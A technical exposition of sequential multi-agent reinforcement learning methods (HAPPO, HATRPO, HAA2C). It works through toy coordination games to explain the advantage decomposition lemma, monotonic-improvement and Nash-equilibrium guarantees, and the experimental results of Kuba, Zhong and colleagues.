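In the doorway example, suppose that one update can change each action's probability by at most a factor of 1.2, and that each agent always moves as far as it can in the direction it prefers. This limit is a little stricter than PPO's clipping. The table compares two agents that update at the same time with two that take turns, with agent 1 going first.

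| Updates | Simultaneous: $q_1 = q_2$ | Return | In turn: $q_1$, $q_2$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.52, 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.67, 0.17 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.87, 0.07 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.98, 0.01 | 1.92 |

The cap prevents the collapse to −1, but the simultaneous agents get stuck hovering around a 0.4 probability of going, with a return just under 0.8. Both prefer to go more often when both are below 0.4 and less often when both are above it. The return still drops at every other update, though by less than 0.003.

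When the agents update in turn, their policies diverge at the second update. Agent 1 moves to 0.43, which is above 0.4, so agent 2 starts to wait more often. From then on, each agent's change strengthens the other's preference. Randomising the update order would only change which agent ends up going through the door first.

When both probabilities are exactly 0.4, the return is 0.8 and neither agent can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if one agent raises its probability by $\delta$ while the other lowers its own by $\delta$, the return rises to $0.8 + 5\delta^2$. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, and a slight change of this kind is enough to move the agents away from it.

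Learning from samples supplies such pushes. Suppose the agents have separate policies and follow the gradient of $J$ with step size $\eta$, still updating simultaneously. The gap between them then changes as

$$(q_1 - q_2)_{\text{new}} = (1+5\eta)\,(q_1-q_2)_{\text{old}}$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, the gap grows by 25% per update, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.09 after ten updates. Two agents that estimate their gradients from random actions will almost never stay exactly equal. The capped agents in the table can also escape. If they start at 0.30 and 0.35, they move to 0.36 and 0.42, and at the next update they move in opposite directions.

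In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give a general argument that separate policies learn an optimal solution to the XOR game even without taking turns. In this close relative of the doorway game, the team earns 1 if the agents act differently and 0 if they act alike. Stochastic gradient methods can escape from points like the ridge, and every other joint policy that isn't optimal has a better one nearby. The policies' starting point determines which of the two optimal solutions they find. The argument covers plain policy gradients with suitable step sizes, but it doesn't cover how long the escape takes.

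Large steps from the ridge can still lower the joint return. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) reports a test on random games in which the best shared policy was unstable in this way. When all the agents switched to their best responses at once after an infinitesimal change to the payoffs, the team's expected payoff fell by 55% to 89% on average, depending on the type of game.

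### What one shared policy cannot do

Noise doesn't help when both agents use the same policy network and observe the same state, because any change to the network changes both agents' behaviour in the same way. With $q_1 = q_2 = q$, the return at the doorway is $4q - 5q^2$, which peaks at 0.8 when $q = 0.4$, or 40% of what two separate policies can achieve. Update order can't change this limit, since the agents have only one policy to update.

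The loss can be much larger with more agents. Kuba and colleagues consider an even number $n$ of agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all the agents share a policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two winning joint actions has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so

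$$J(\theta) = 2\,[\theta(1-\theta)]^{n/2} \le 2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The inequality holds because $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 0.5$, where it equals 1/4. Four agents can get at most an eighth of the optimum, and ten can get at most about 0.2%.

This is a worst case, because only two of the many ways to split the team in half earn the reward. If any even split earned it, ten agents choosing at random would succeed about 25% of the time. The proof also assumes that the shared network doesn't receive each agent's index.

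Fu and colleagues tested the effect of adding the index in a game much like the doorway. Two agents must cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and one has to step aside for the other. A plain shared policy scored −0.64, while two separate policies and a shared policy with an index both reached the best possible score of −0.48.

Separate networks have a disadvantage in larger tasks because each learns from only one agent's experience. On the StarCraft map 5m vs 6m, Fu and colleagues' shared network that also received each agent's index won 89% of its games, compared with 44% for separate networks and 35% for the plain shared network. On MMM2, the plain shared network won 92% and separate networks only 13%. Separate networks did clearly better than the shared network with an index in three of six simulated football tasks, which involve fewer agents. The limit on shared policies is therefore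 a reason to let agents behave differently, but separate networks are only one way to do that.

### Which part of the harm comes from what

In the doorway example, the joint return falls from 0.75 to −1 only when the agents take large steps simultaneously. Capping the step size prevents the fall, and so does updating the agents one at a time, even if each moves to its full best response. The same is true in the product game, where the threshold is a step of 0.5.

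Smaller steps do much less to close the gap between 0.8 and 2, which exists because the agents behave alike. If the agents have separate policies, updating them in turn breaks the tie at once, while simultaneous updates leave it in place until noise breaks it. If they share one policy with no agent index, the gap is permanent, whatever the step size or the order of updates.

Taking turns is less safe in practice than these games suggest. Each game has a single state and the agents know the exact return, so an agent that updates while the others keep their policies fixed can't lower the return. In a game with many states, a new policy also changes which states the team visits, and agents have to estimate their advantages from limited data.

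## HAPPO: updating agents one after another

In the doorway game, taking turns is easy because the second agent knows exactly how its partner has changed and what each action is now worth. In larger tasks, the agents have to estimate both from data. Collecting a new batch after every agent's update would take ten batches per round for a team of ten, so HAPPO updates all the agents in turn from a single batch. Kuba and colleagues first proved a guarantee for an exact procedure, then replaced the parts that required too much computation.

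### Splitting the joint advantage

Number the agents in the order in which they update, so that agent 1 goes first. Let $Q_\pi^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m})$ be the expected return if agents 1 to $m$ take the actions $a^{1:m}$ in state $s$, the remaining agents choose according to their policies, and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. When $m = 0$ this is the state's value $V_\pi(s)$, and when $m = n$ it is the joint action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$. Agent $m$'s advantage, given what its predecessors did, is

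$$A_\pi^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q_\pi^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m}) - Q_\pi^{1:m-1}(s, a^{1:m-1})$$

The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma states that these advantages add up to the joint advantage:

$$A_\pi(s, a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_\pi^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)$$

To see why, write the sum out:

$$(Q_\pi^{1} - V_\pi) + (Q_\pi^{1:2} - Q_\pi^{1}) + \dots + (Q_\pi^{1:n} - Q_\pi^{1:n-1})$$

In this telescoping sum, each bracket subtracts the value that the previous one added, so everything cancels except $Q_\pi^{1:n} - V_\pi$, the joint advantage. The same cancellation works for the first $m$ agents alone.

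The table shows the split for the doorway game when both agents go with probability 0.3 and the joint return is 0.75.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's advantage | Agent 2's advantage, given agent 1's action | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| Waits | Goes | −0.15 | +1.40 | +1.25 |
| Goes | Waits | +0.35 | +0.90 | +1.25 |
| Goes | Goes | +0.35 | −2.10 | −1.75 |

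If each agent looked only at its own average advantage, going would be worth +0.35 to each, for a total of +0.70, but the true joint advantage of both going is −1.75. The lemma gives the right total because agent 2's term takes agent 1's action into account. It also suggests a way to find a good joint action, in which agent 1 picks an action with a positive advantage, agent 2 picks one that is positive given agent 1's choice, and so on. The joint advantage must then be positive too. Here agent 1 goes, agent 2 waits, and the total is +1.25.

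The update order changes each agent's share of the joint advantage, but not the total. In the lifting game, suppose robot 1 lifts while robot 2 waits, for a joint advantage of −0.077. If robot 1 goes first, its lifting has an advantage of +0.077 and robot 2's waiting has an advantage of −0.154. If robot 2 goes first, its waiting has an advantage of −0.077 and robot 1's lifting has an advantage of 0, because once robot 2 has waited, robot 1 cannot collect the item whatever it does.

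Kuba and colleagues stress that the lemma holds in every cooperative Markov game. It does not require the restrictions that methods such as QMIX place on how the agents' separate values combine into a joint value.

### A lower bound on the new joint return

The lemma describes one joint action in one state, whereas an update changes whole policies. Write $\bar\pi^m$ for agent $m$'s new policy and $\rho_\pi(s)$ for the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old joint policy, counting later visits at a discount. The gain that agent $m$'s change promises is

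$$L^m = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\ \mathbb{E}_{a^{1:m-1} \sim \bar\pi^{1:m-1},\ a^m \sim \bar\pi^m}\left[A_\pi^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)\right]$$

Here the predecessors already act under their new policies, but the team visits each state as often as it did before the update. Kuba and colleagues prove that

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left[L^m - C D_m\right], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

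where $D_m$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent $m$'s old and new policies in any state, and $\xi$ is the size of the largest joint advantage. The constant $C$ also appears in one of the penalties of Su and Lu's DPO.

The proof treats the whole team as one agent and applies the single-agent trust-region bound to the joint policy. It then uses the lemma to replace the joint advantage with the sum of the agents' advantages. The penalty still depends on the divergence between the two joint policies. Because the agents choose their actions independently, the joint divergence in any state is the sum of the individual ones. The largest value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the largest values, so replacing the maximum joint divergence with the sum of the agents' $D_m$ can only make the bound more conservative.

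The penalty is needed because new policies change how often the team visits each state, and $L^m$ does not include this effect. If $\gamma = 0$, future states don't affect the return, so $C = 0$ and the bound becomes an equality. The agents can then safely make full best responses in turn, as they did at the doorway.

The penalty is very large at a typical discount factor. Suppose the team plays the doorway game repeatedly with $\gamma = 0.99$. The largest advantage is 1.75, so $C = 69{,}300$. If agent 1 raises its probability of going from 0.3 by a small amount $d$, the predicted gain is $50d$ and the penalty is about $165{,}000d^2$. The gain minus the penalty is therefore largest when $d$ is about 0.00015. Such a small step is unnecessary here, because the game has only one state and the policy can't change how often each state is visited, but the bound must also hold in games where it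 can.

### Why the joint return cannot fall

The exact procedure follows directly from the bound. In each round the agents compute the advantages of the current joint policy and draw a random order. Each agent in turn then chooses the policy that maximises its own term, given its predecessors' new policies:

$$\bar\pi^m = \arg\max_{\pi^m}\left[L^m(\bar\pi^{1:m-1}, \pi^m) - C D_m\right]$$

An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy, whatever its predecessors have done. Its divergence is then zero, and so is its promised gain, because $Q_\pi^{1:m-1}$ is by definition the average of $Q_\pi^{1:m}$ over agent $m$'s old action probabilities. In the doorway game, agent 2's average advantage under its old policy is $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times (-2.10) = 0$ if agent 1 goes and $0.7 \times (-0.60) + 0.3 \times 1.40 = 0$ if agent 1 waits.

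Each agent can always get zero by keeping its current policy, so its best choice has a value of at least zero. No term in the sum is therefore negative, which gives monotonic improvement, $J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi)$.

Agents don't have this safe option when they update simultaneously, because each ignores how its change interacts with its partner's. When the doorway agents take turns, agent 2 maximises its gain $(2 - 5(q_1 + \Delta_1))\Delta_2$, which includes the interaction. If the interaction is harmful enough, agent 2 changes direction or stays where it is.

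The penalty here uses the divergence itself, not its square root, so for small steps it grows only with the square of the step. An agent with something to gain can therefore always find a step small enough that the gain exceeds the penalty. Under DPO's exact penalties, every agent always keeps its current policy, which would make the guarantee useless.

The guarantee covers a whole round, not each agent's step within it. Agent 2 relies on advantages and state visits from before the round, although agent 1's change has already altered both. Agent 2's update can therefore undo part of agent 1's gain, but the team can't end the round below where it started. *B2MAPO* (2024), which proposes updating agents in batches, makes the same point about HAPPO. The bound for one agent's step contains a term that the agent cannot control, so the return can fall at that step even if every policy changes only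 a little.

### Why the agents end at a Nash equilibrium

Monotonic improvement alone would allow the team to stop anywhere. Kuba and colleagues prove a stronger result about where the exact procedure leads.

The joint return never falls, and it can't exceed the largest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so it converges. The policies might keep changing, but they stay within a closed and bounded set, so the sequence of joint policies has at least one limit point, which it approaches again and again. By the theorem, every limit point is a Nash equilibrium.

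Because the return converges, the improvement per round shrinks to zero. That improvement is at least as large as the sum of the agents' terms, and no term is negative, so each term must also shrink to zero. The first agent updates before any partner has changed, so its term is the most it can gain, after the penalty, against partners that keep their policies. The order is random and every agent has a fixed chance of going first, so at a limit point no agent can have a positive gain after the penalty.

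If an agent could do better in some state by shifting a probability $d$ towards another action, the gain would be proportional to $d$ and the penalty roughly to $d^2$, so a small enough shift would leave a positive total. In the repeated doorway game, for example, $50d - 165{,}000d^2$ is positive for any $d$ below about 0.0003. The previous step ruled out positive totals, so no such action exists. Every agent therefore already plays a best response to the others in every state, which makes the joint policy a Nash equilibrium.

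Kuba and colleagues attribute this result partly to the random order, though a fixed order would probably also work for the exact procedure. Once agent 1 has nothing left to gain, it keeps its policy, so agent 2 also faces unchanged partners, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the team reaches. With any positive penalty, doorway agents that start at the poor equilibrium, where both go with probability 0.4, stay there. The proof also assumes that every policy gives each action at least a small fixed probability. If that minimum is 0.01, the doorway agents' best return is 1.95, which they get by going with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

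### One advantage estimate for every agent

The exact procedure requires an advantage for agent $m$ that depends on its predecessors' actions. Learning these advantages directly would require a separate function for every agent and every possible set of predecessors. Because the update order is random, any subset of the other agents can come before a given agent, so a team of ten would need $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ functions.

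Kuba and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy so that its averages match those of another. They prove that in every state

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^{1:m-1} \sim \bar\pi^{1:m-1},\ a^m \sim \hat\pi^m}\left[A_\pi^m\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\hat\pi^m(a^m \mid s)}{\pi^m(a^m \mid s)} - 1\right)\frac{\bar\pi^{1:m-1}(a^{1:m-1} \mid s)}{\pi^{1:m-1}(a^{1:m-1} \mid s)}\,A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

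where $\hat\pi^m$ is any policy that agent $m$ is considering. The left side is what agent $m$ wants to know. The right side needs only actions sampled from the old joint policy, the joint advantage, and the agents' action probabilities.

Multiplying out the bracket shows why it works. The first product weights the data as if agents 1 to $m$ had new policies and the rest old ones, so it averages to the joint gain from the first $m$ agents' changes. The second product, from the −1, averages to the gain from the first $m-1$ agents' changes alone. By the lemma, the difference is agent $m$'s own contribution.

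The −1 part doesn't depend on the policy that agent $m$ is choosing, so it has no effect on the gradient and the algorithm can leave it out. What remains is the agent's own ratio times a corrected advantage:

$$M_m = \hat A(s,a)\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{\bar\pi^j(a^j \mid s)}{\pi^j(a^j \mid s)}$$

HAPPO uses one centralised critic to compute the advantage estimate $\hat A$ by generalised advantage estimation. Each agent multiplies this shared estimate by the policy ratios of the agents updated before it. MADDPG, an earlier method with centralised training, instead trains a separate centralised critic for each agent.

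We can check this with 100 plays of the doorway game in which both agents go with probability 0.30 and each joint action occurs exactly as often as expected. Agent 1 then raises its probability of going to 0.36, so its ratio is $0.36/0.30 = 1.2$ for going and $0.64/0.70 \approx 0.914$ for waiting.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Plays | Joint advantage | Agent 1's ratio | Corrected advantage $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
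| Waits | Waits | 49 | −0.75 | 0.914 | −0.686 |
| Waits | Goes | 21 | +1.25 | 0.914 | +1.143 |
| Goes | Waits | 21 | +1.25 | 1.2 | +1.5 |
| Goes | Goes | 9 | −1.75 | 1.2 | −2.1 |

Without the correction, agent 2's average advantage is +0.35 over the 30 plays in which it went and −0.15 over the 70 in which it waited, so its incentive to go is the difference, 0.5. With the correction, the averages are +0.17 and −0.03, and the incentive falls to 0.2. This matches the exact figure, $2 - 5 \times 0.36 = 0.2$, although agent 2 never played against agent 1's new policy.

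In the next round, when agent 1 moves from 0.36 to 0.43, the correction reverses agent 2's decision. Agent 2's incentive to go more often is 0.2 without the correction and −0.16 with it.

The correction adds noise, especially for agents late in the order. In a team of ten with $\epsilon = 0.2$, if every predecessor's ratio stays inside the clipping band, the last agent's weights can range from $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$ to $1.2^9 \approx 5.2$, so a few samples can dominate its update. A random order at least prevents the same agent from always being last.

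### HATRPO: a limit on each agent's change

The exact penalty needs the largest divergence over all states, which is impractical to compute when there are many. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) instead lets each agent maximise its corrected objective on condition that its average divergence over the visited states stays below a threshold $\delta$. It approximates the objective as linear and the divergence as quadratic, which gives the update

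$$\theta^m_{\text{new}} = \theta^m_{\text{old}} + \beta^j\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\ H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the average of $M_m \nabla\log\pi^m(a^m \mid s)$ over the batch and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence. A standard numerical method, conjugate gradient, finds $H^{-1}g$ without inverting the matrix. The factor $\beta$ is below 1, and $j$ starts at 0 and increases until the estimated objective improves by a set fraction of the predicted amount. Before that check, the step always goes to the edge of the limit, however small the gain. In the doorway game with $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that goes with probability 0.30 would first try to move by about 0.065 whether its incentive was 0.5 or 0.2. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) criticises the use of one threshold for every agent, because some have more to gain from a large change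 than others, and proposes two variants, HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W, that divide the allowance unevenly.

### The HAPPO update

HAPPO replaces the limit with PPO's clipping and so avoids second derivatives. For this reason *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as a first-order approximation of HATRPO's objective. With $\rho_m$ as the ratio of agent $m$'s new to old probability for the action it took, agent $m$ maximises

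$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_m M_m,\ \text{clip}(\rho_m,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,M_m\right)\right]$$

The objective is PPO's with $M_m$ in place of the advantage estimate. Agent 1 has no predecessors, so $M_1 = \hat A$, and its update is the same as in MAPPO with separate networks. The two methods differ from the second agent onwards.

One round of training runs as follows:

```
Start with a separate policy network for each agent and one critic.

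Repeat:
    Run the joint policy and store states, observations,
        actions, action probabilities and rewards.
    Use the critic to estimate the joint advantage of every stored step.
    Set M to these advantage estimates.
    Draw a random order of the agents.

For each agent in that order:
        Take several gradient steps on the clipped objective,
            holding M fixed.
        For every stored step, multiply M by
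            (agent's new probability of its stored action)
            / (its old probability of that action).

    Train the critic to predict the observed returns.
```

In the doorway game, clipping stops each agent at the edge of the band. After agent 1 has moved to 0.36, agent 2's objective rises as it goes more often, by 0.06 per unit of its ratio for going. At a ratio of 1.2, agent 2 also goes with probability 0.36. Beyond that point, the contribution from plays in which it went while agent 1 waited stops growing, but the penalty from collisions keeps growing, so the objective falls by 0.18 per unit and agent 2 stops at 0.36.

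HAPPO clips only the agent's own ratio. The code listing for HAPPO in *FP3O* (2023) multiplies both the clipped and the unclipped product by the predecessors' factor, which is itself left unclipped. Unlike the formula, the listing also averages only over the steps in which the agent was active and adds a bonus for randomness.

Clipping also acts on a slightly different quantity from the one in the theory, because the corrected advantage $M_m$ includes the predecessors' contributions as well as agent $m$'s own. While all the ratios stay inside the band, the predecessors' part averages out to a constant and doesn't affect the expected gradient. It can matter once a ratio leaves the band. For example, if the predecessors did very well and agent $m$ chose slightly badly, the joint advantage may still be positive, so the clip caps the reward for repeating a poor action instead of leaving the full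 penalty in place. Zhong and colleagues show that the clipped objective equals agent $m$'s exact expected gain minus a term that is never negative and is zero while the ratios stay inside the band. Clipping therefore works like a penalty that starts only after the policy has moved some distance.

As with MAPPO, the clipping range and the number of passes over the data need tuning. Kuba and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$ and five passes for both StarCraft and simulated robots. In later robot experiments, Zhong and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.05$ or $0.1$ and five to fifteen passes.

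The agents can't update in parallel because each one needs its predecessors' finished policies. However, Zhong and colleagues conclude from their own measurements that the extra computing time need not be a concern.

HAPPO also relies on separate networks. If two agents share parameters, updating the first one changes the second before its turn, so the stored ratios no longer match the agents' actual changes. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this "policy updating baseline drift" and show that it arises even when only agents of the same type share a network.

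## HAA2C and the wider family of sequential methods

The monotonic-improvement proof behind HAPPO covers an exact procedure with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but HAPPO replaces that penalty with clipping. Kuba, Feng and colleagues (2022) closed part of this gap in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning*. They proved a theorem about a general template for sequential methods, showed that HAPPO's clipped objective fits the template, and used it to derive new methods, including HAA2C.

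### A template with three parts

Every method in the family computes the advantages of the current joint policy, draws a random order and updates the agents in turn. The methods differ in three choices.

The first is the drift, a penalty $\mathcal{D}^m(\hat\pi^m \mid s)$ on how far agent $m$'s candidate policy $\hat\pi^m$ has moved from its old policy $\pi^m$ in state $s$. It is never negative, and both its value and its slope are zero at the old policy, so a tiny change incurs almost no penalty. It may depend on the new policies of the agent's predecessors. The second is the neighbourhood $\mathcal{U}^m$, the set of policies the agent may choose from, which must include every policy within some fixed distance of the old one. The third is the sampling distribution $\beta_\pi(s)$, which sets the weight of each state. It must give every state some weight and vary continuously with the joint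 policy.

Agent $m$ then chooses

$$\bar\pi^m = \arg\max_{\hat\pi^m \in\, \mathcal{U}^m} \sum_s \beta_\pi(s)\left[\mathbb{E}_{a^{1:m-1} \sim \bar\pi^{1:m-1},\ a^m \sim \hat\pi^m}\left[A_\pi^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)\right] - \mathcal{D}^m(\hat\pi^m \mid s)\right]$$

The theorem states that any method of this form, in a cooperative Markov game, produces joint policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ with

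$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k), \qquad \lim_{k\to\infty} V_{\pi_k} = V^{\text{NE}}, \qquad \lim_{k\to\infty} J(\pi_k) = J^{\text{NE}}$$

where $V^{\text{NE}}$ and $J^{\text{NE}}$ are the values and the joint return of some Nash equilibrium. In words, the joint return never falls, the values and the return settle at those of an equilibrium, and every limit point of the joint policies is a Nash equilibrium.

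### Why no step is too large

The proof of the first claim uses the fact that an agent's old policy scores exactly zero in every state. If the agent's chosen policy scored below zero in some state, the agent could raise its total by switching back to its old policy in that state alone, so the chosen policy wouldn't have been the best. Each agent's score is therefore at least zero in every state, and by the decomposition lemma the new joint policy's average advantage over the old one is non-negative in every state.

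Let $g$ be the smallest change in value, $V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)$, over all states. The change in any state is at least the average advantage plus $\gamma$ times the average change in the next state. The average advantage is not negative and the average change is at least $g$, so $g \ge \gamma g$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $g$ can't be negative.

The trust-region bound needs its large penalty because a new policy can send the team more often into states where it does worse. Here the team does at least as well in every state, so it doesn't matter which states it visits. In the repeated doorway game, the trust-region penalty limited an agent to a step of about 0.00015. With no drift and no restriction on the neighbourhood, the template lets the same agent, which goes with probability 0.3, raise that probability to 1 in a single update.

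The second part of the proof, on convergence, has a weak point when there is no drift. It treats an agent's best update as a continuous function of the current joint policy, but a best response can jump. At the doorway, it switches from always going to always waiting as the partner's probability of going passes 0.4. In a game with finitely many states and actions, a different argument reaches the same conclusion, provided that agents break ties by choosing a single action. After one round, every agent plays one fixed action in each state, and only finitely many such joint policies exist. If the joint policy is not an equilibrium, some agent can gain by changing its own policy. That agent has a fixed chance of updating first, and when it does, the value of at least one state strictly rises. Because no value ever falls, this can happen only finitely many times.

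### Where each method fits

| Method | Drift | Neighbourhood | States come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HATRPO | Zero | Policies within an average divergence of $\delta$ | The current joint policy |
| HAPPO | A penalty outside the clipping band | All policies | The current joint policy |
| HAA2C | Zero | All policies | The current joint policy |
| HADDPG, HATD3 | Zero | All deterministic policies | A store of past experience |

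HAPPO's drift is the part of the objective that clipping removes:

$$\mathcal{D}^m = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \left[\rho_m - \text{clip}(\rho_m,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\right] A_\pi^{1:m}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_m$ is agent $m$'s probability ratio and $A_\pi^{1:m}$ is the combined advantage of agents 1 to $m$. The average is over the predecessors' new policies and agent $m$'s old one. This term is never negative, and it is zero inside the band, so its slope at the old policy is also zero.

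In the doorway example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, agent 1 has already raised its probability of going, from 0.30 to 0.36. If agent 2 also moves to 0.36, its expected gain is 0.012 and its drift is zero. If it moves to 0.42, the expected gain doubles to 0.024, but the drift is 0.048, so its score falls to −0.024.

HAA2C has no drift and lets each agent choose any policy, so it trivially satisfies the template's conditions. In its exact version, the agents make full best responses in sequence, which solves the doorway game in one round.

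HADDPG and HATD3 apply the same idea to deterministic policies, which output one action instead of a probability for each. Their critic takes the joint action as input, so they don't need to reweight data. Each agent uses the critic to evaluate its candidate action together with its predecessors' new actions and its successors' old ones. HATD3 adds refinements from the single-agent method TD3, including a second critic and less frequent policy updates. Zhong and colleagues also built HAD3QN for discrete actions, but report that it scales poorly as the number of agents grows.

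### One iteration of HAA2C

In independent A2C, as Papoudakis and colleagues define it, each agent has its own actor and a local critic that takes only that agent's history as input. Multi-agent A2C (MAA2C) keeps the separate actors but uses a centralised critic, which estimates the value of the global state. All agents update simultaneously with the same joint advantage estimate. Like single-agent A2C, both methods make a single pass over each batch.

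HAA2C's objective for agent $m$ is HAPPO's without the clip:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi}\left[\rho_m M_m\right]$$

where $M_m$ is again the joint advantage estimate multiplied by the predecessors' policy ratios.

An iteration of HAA2C follows the same steps as a round of HAPPO, except that each agent takes its gradient steps on the unclipped objective. The agents collect a batch, and the centralised critic estimates the joint advantages. The agents then update one at a time in a random order, and the algorithm recalculates the correction after each update. The critic then trains on the observed returns.

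| | Independent A2C | MAA2C | HAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic input | One agent's history | Global state | Global state |
| Advantage used by each agent | Its own estimate | The joint estimate | The joint estimate, corrected for predecessors |
| Passes over each batch | One | One | Three to five |
| Update order | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | In turn, at random |

At the start of an agent's first pass, its ratio $\rho_m$ is 1 everywhere, so the gradient is the ordinary A2C gradient with $M_m$ in place of the advantage. If HAA2C made only one pass, it would differ from MAA2C with separate networks only in the correction for predecessors. Later passes reuse the batch, and $\rho_m$ reweights it to account for the changes in the agent's own policy.

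Without clipping, the objective does not limit those weights. If nine agents in a team of ten each doubled the probability of their stored action at some step, that step's weight in the last agent's update would be multiplied by 512. Multi-agent policy gradient estimates are noisy even without this effect, and Zhong and colleagues cite a proof that their variance grows linearly with the number of agents.

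### A few gradient steps instead of a maximisation

The theorem assumes that each agent finds the best policy available to it, whereas HAA2C only takes a few steps towards that policy. Suppose that each pass changes a doorway agent's probability of going by 0.05 times its incentive, and that each agent makes five passes. Agent 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.425, and agent 2 then drops from 0.30 to about 0.27. The joint return rises from 0.75 to 0.82, while exact maximisation would have raised it to 2. In this game, partial maximisation only slows the team's improvement, because with a single state any step towards an agent's best policy raises the return.

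Games with many states are riskier, because the proof assumes an agent can change its policy in one state without changing it in the others. A neural network often can't do that, because it uses the same parameters in every state. Suppose a robot can go forward or stop in each of two rooms. Going forward in the first room gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, where going forward gives a reward of −10. Stopping gives a reward of 0, and the run ends when the robot stops or leaves the second room.

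If the robot can choose separately in each room, the exact update makes it go forward in the first room and stop in the second, for a return of 1. If its network can't tell the rooms apart, it goes forward with the same probability $p$ in both, and its return, ignoring discounting, is $p - 10p^2$. At a starting value of $p = 0.02$, the robot rarely sees the second room, so the estimated gain is 0.6 per unit increase in $p$. HAA2C's objective is linear in $p$ and highest at $p = 1$, where the true return is −9. Any $p$ above 0.08 gives a lower return than the starting value. PPO's clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would stop the increase at $p = 0.024$.

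Taking only a few small steps therefore protects HAA2C as well as making it inexact. The learning rate and the number of passes limit how far the policy moves, which HAA2C's objective does not, but this limit is not one of the neighbourhoods in the theorem. Zhong and colleagues' settings are consistent with this protective role. On three of five simulated-robot tasks, HAA2C's learning rate was a fifth or a tenth of HAPPO's, and HAA2C never made more than five passes, while HAPPO made up to 15.

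With continuous actions, the exact update may not exist. In the product game, where the reward is $a_1a_2$, agent 1 has no best response to a partner with a positive mean action, because a larger action always gives a higher expected reward. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the state and action sets are finite or, more generally, closed and bounded.

### What the experiments found

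The only direct test of HAA2C against MAA2C is in the 2022 paper by Kuba and colleagues. They ran MAA2C with a shared policy network and with separate ones, on StarCraft maps and on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each agent controls some of the joints. All methods used batches of 3,200 steps in StarCraft and 4,000 in MuJoCo. The paper reports learning curves but no table of scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

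In StarCraft, HAA2C generally earned higher rewards than both versions of MAA2C, with lower variance. The gap was larger in MuJoCo, where MAA2C with a shared network failed completely and MAA2C with separate networks trailed by a significant margin. The comparison with separate networks is more informative about updating in turn, because HAA2C also gives each agent its own network. It may not isolate the effect of update order, though, because Kuba and colleagues list five passes per batch for HAA2C and give no figure for MAA2C, which normally makes one. Some of the advantage could therefore come from reusing the data. They say they aimed to check the theory and make existing methods more robust, not to set records.

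Zhong and colleagues tested HAA2C again in 2023, this time against MAPPO and other sequential methods. The first benchmark was the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which simple agents move around a plane. It had three cooperative tasks:

- In Spread, agents cover a set of targets without colliding.
- In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another where to go.
- In Reference, the agents guide each other.

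Each task had a discrete-action and a continuous-action version. Zhong and colleagues summed the agents' individual rewards into one shared reward and trained HAA2C, HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO for 10 million steps each, with three random seeds.

With discrete actions, HAA2C performed as well as HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO. With continuous actions, its results varied more between runs and it had more trouble reaching the same returns. HAPPO solved all six versions. Zhong and colleagues attribute HAA2C's weakness to the fact that, as discussed above, it can't carry out its update exactly in practice and doesn't constrain the size of the change. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by adding a constraint to HAA2C and leaving everything else the same.

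HAA2C did better on five MuJoCo tasks with two to six agents. Zhong and colleagues describe its learning as strong and steady on most of them, based on at least three seeds. These tasks also have continuous actions, so continuous control alone can't explain HAA2C's trouble in the particle tasks. Tuning may be one reason for the difference, because HAA2C had its own settings for each MuJoCo task, including a learning rate that decayed during training, whereas in the particle tasks it used the same fixed learning rate as the other on-policy methods.

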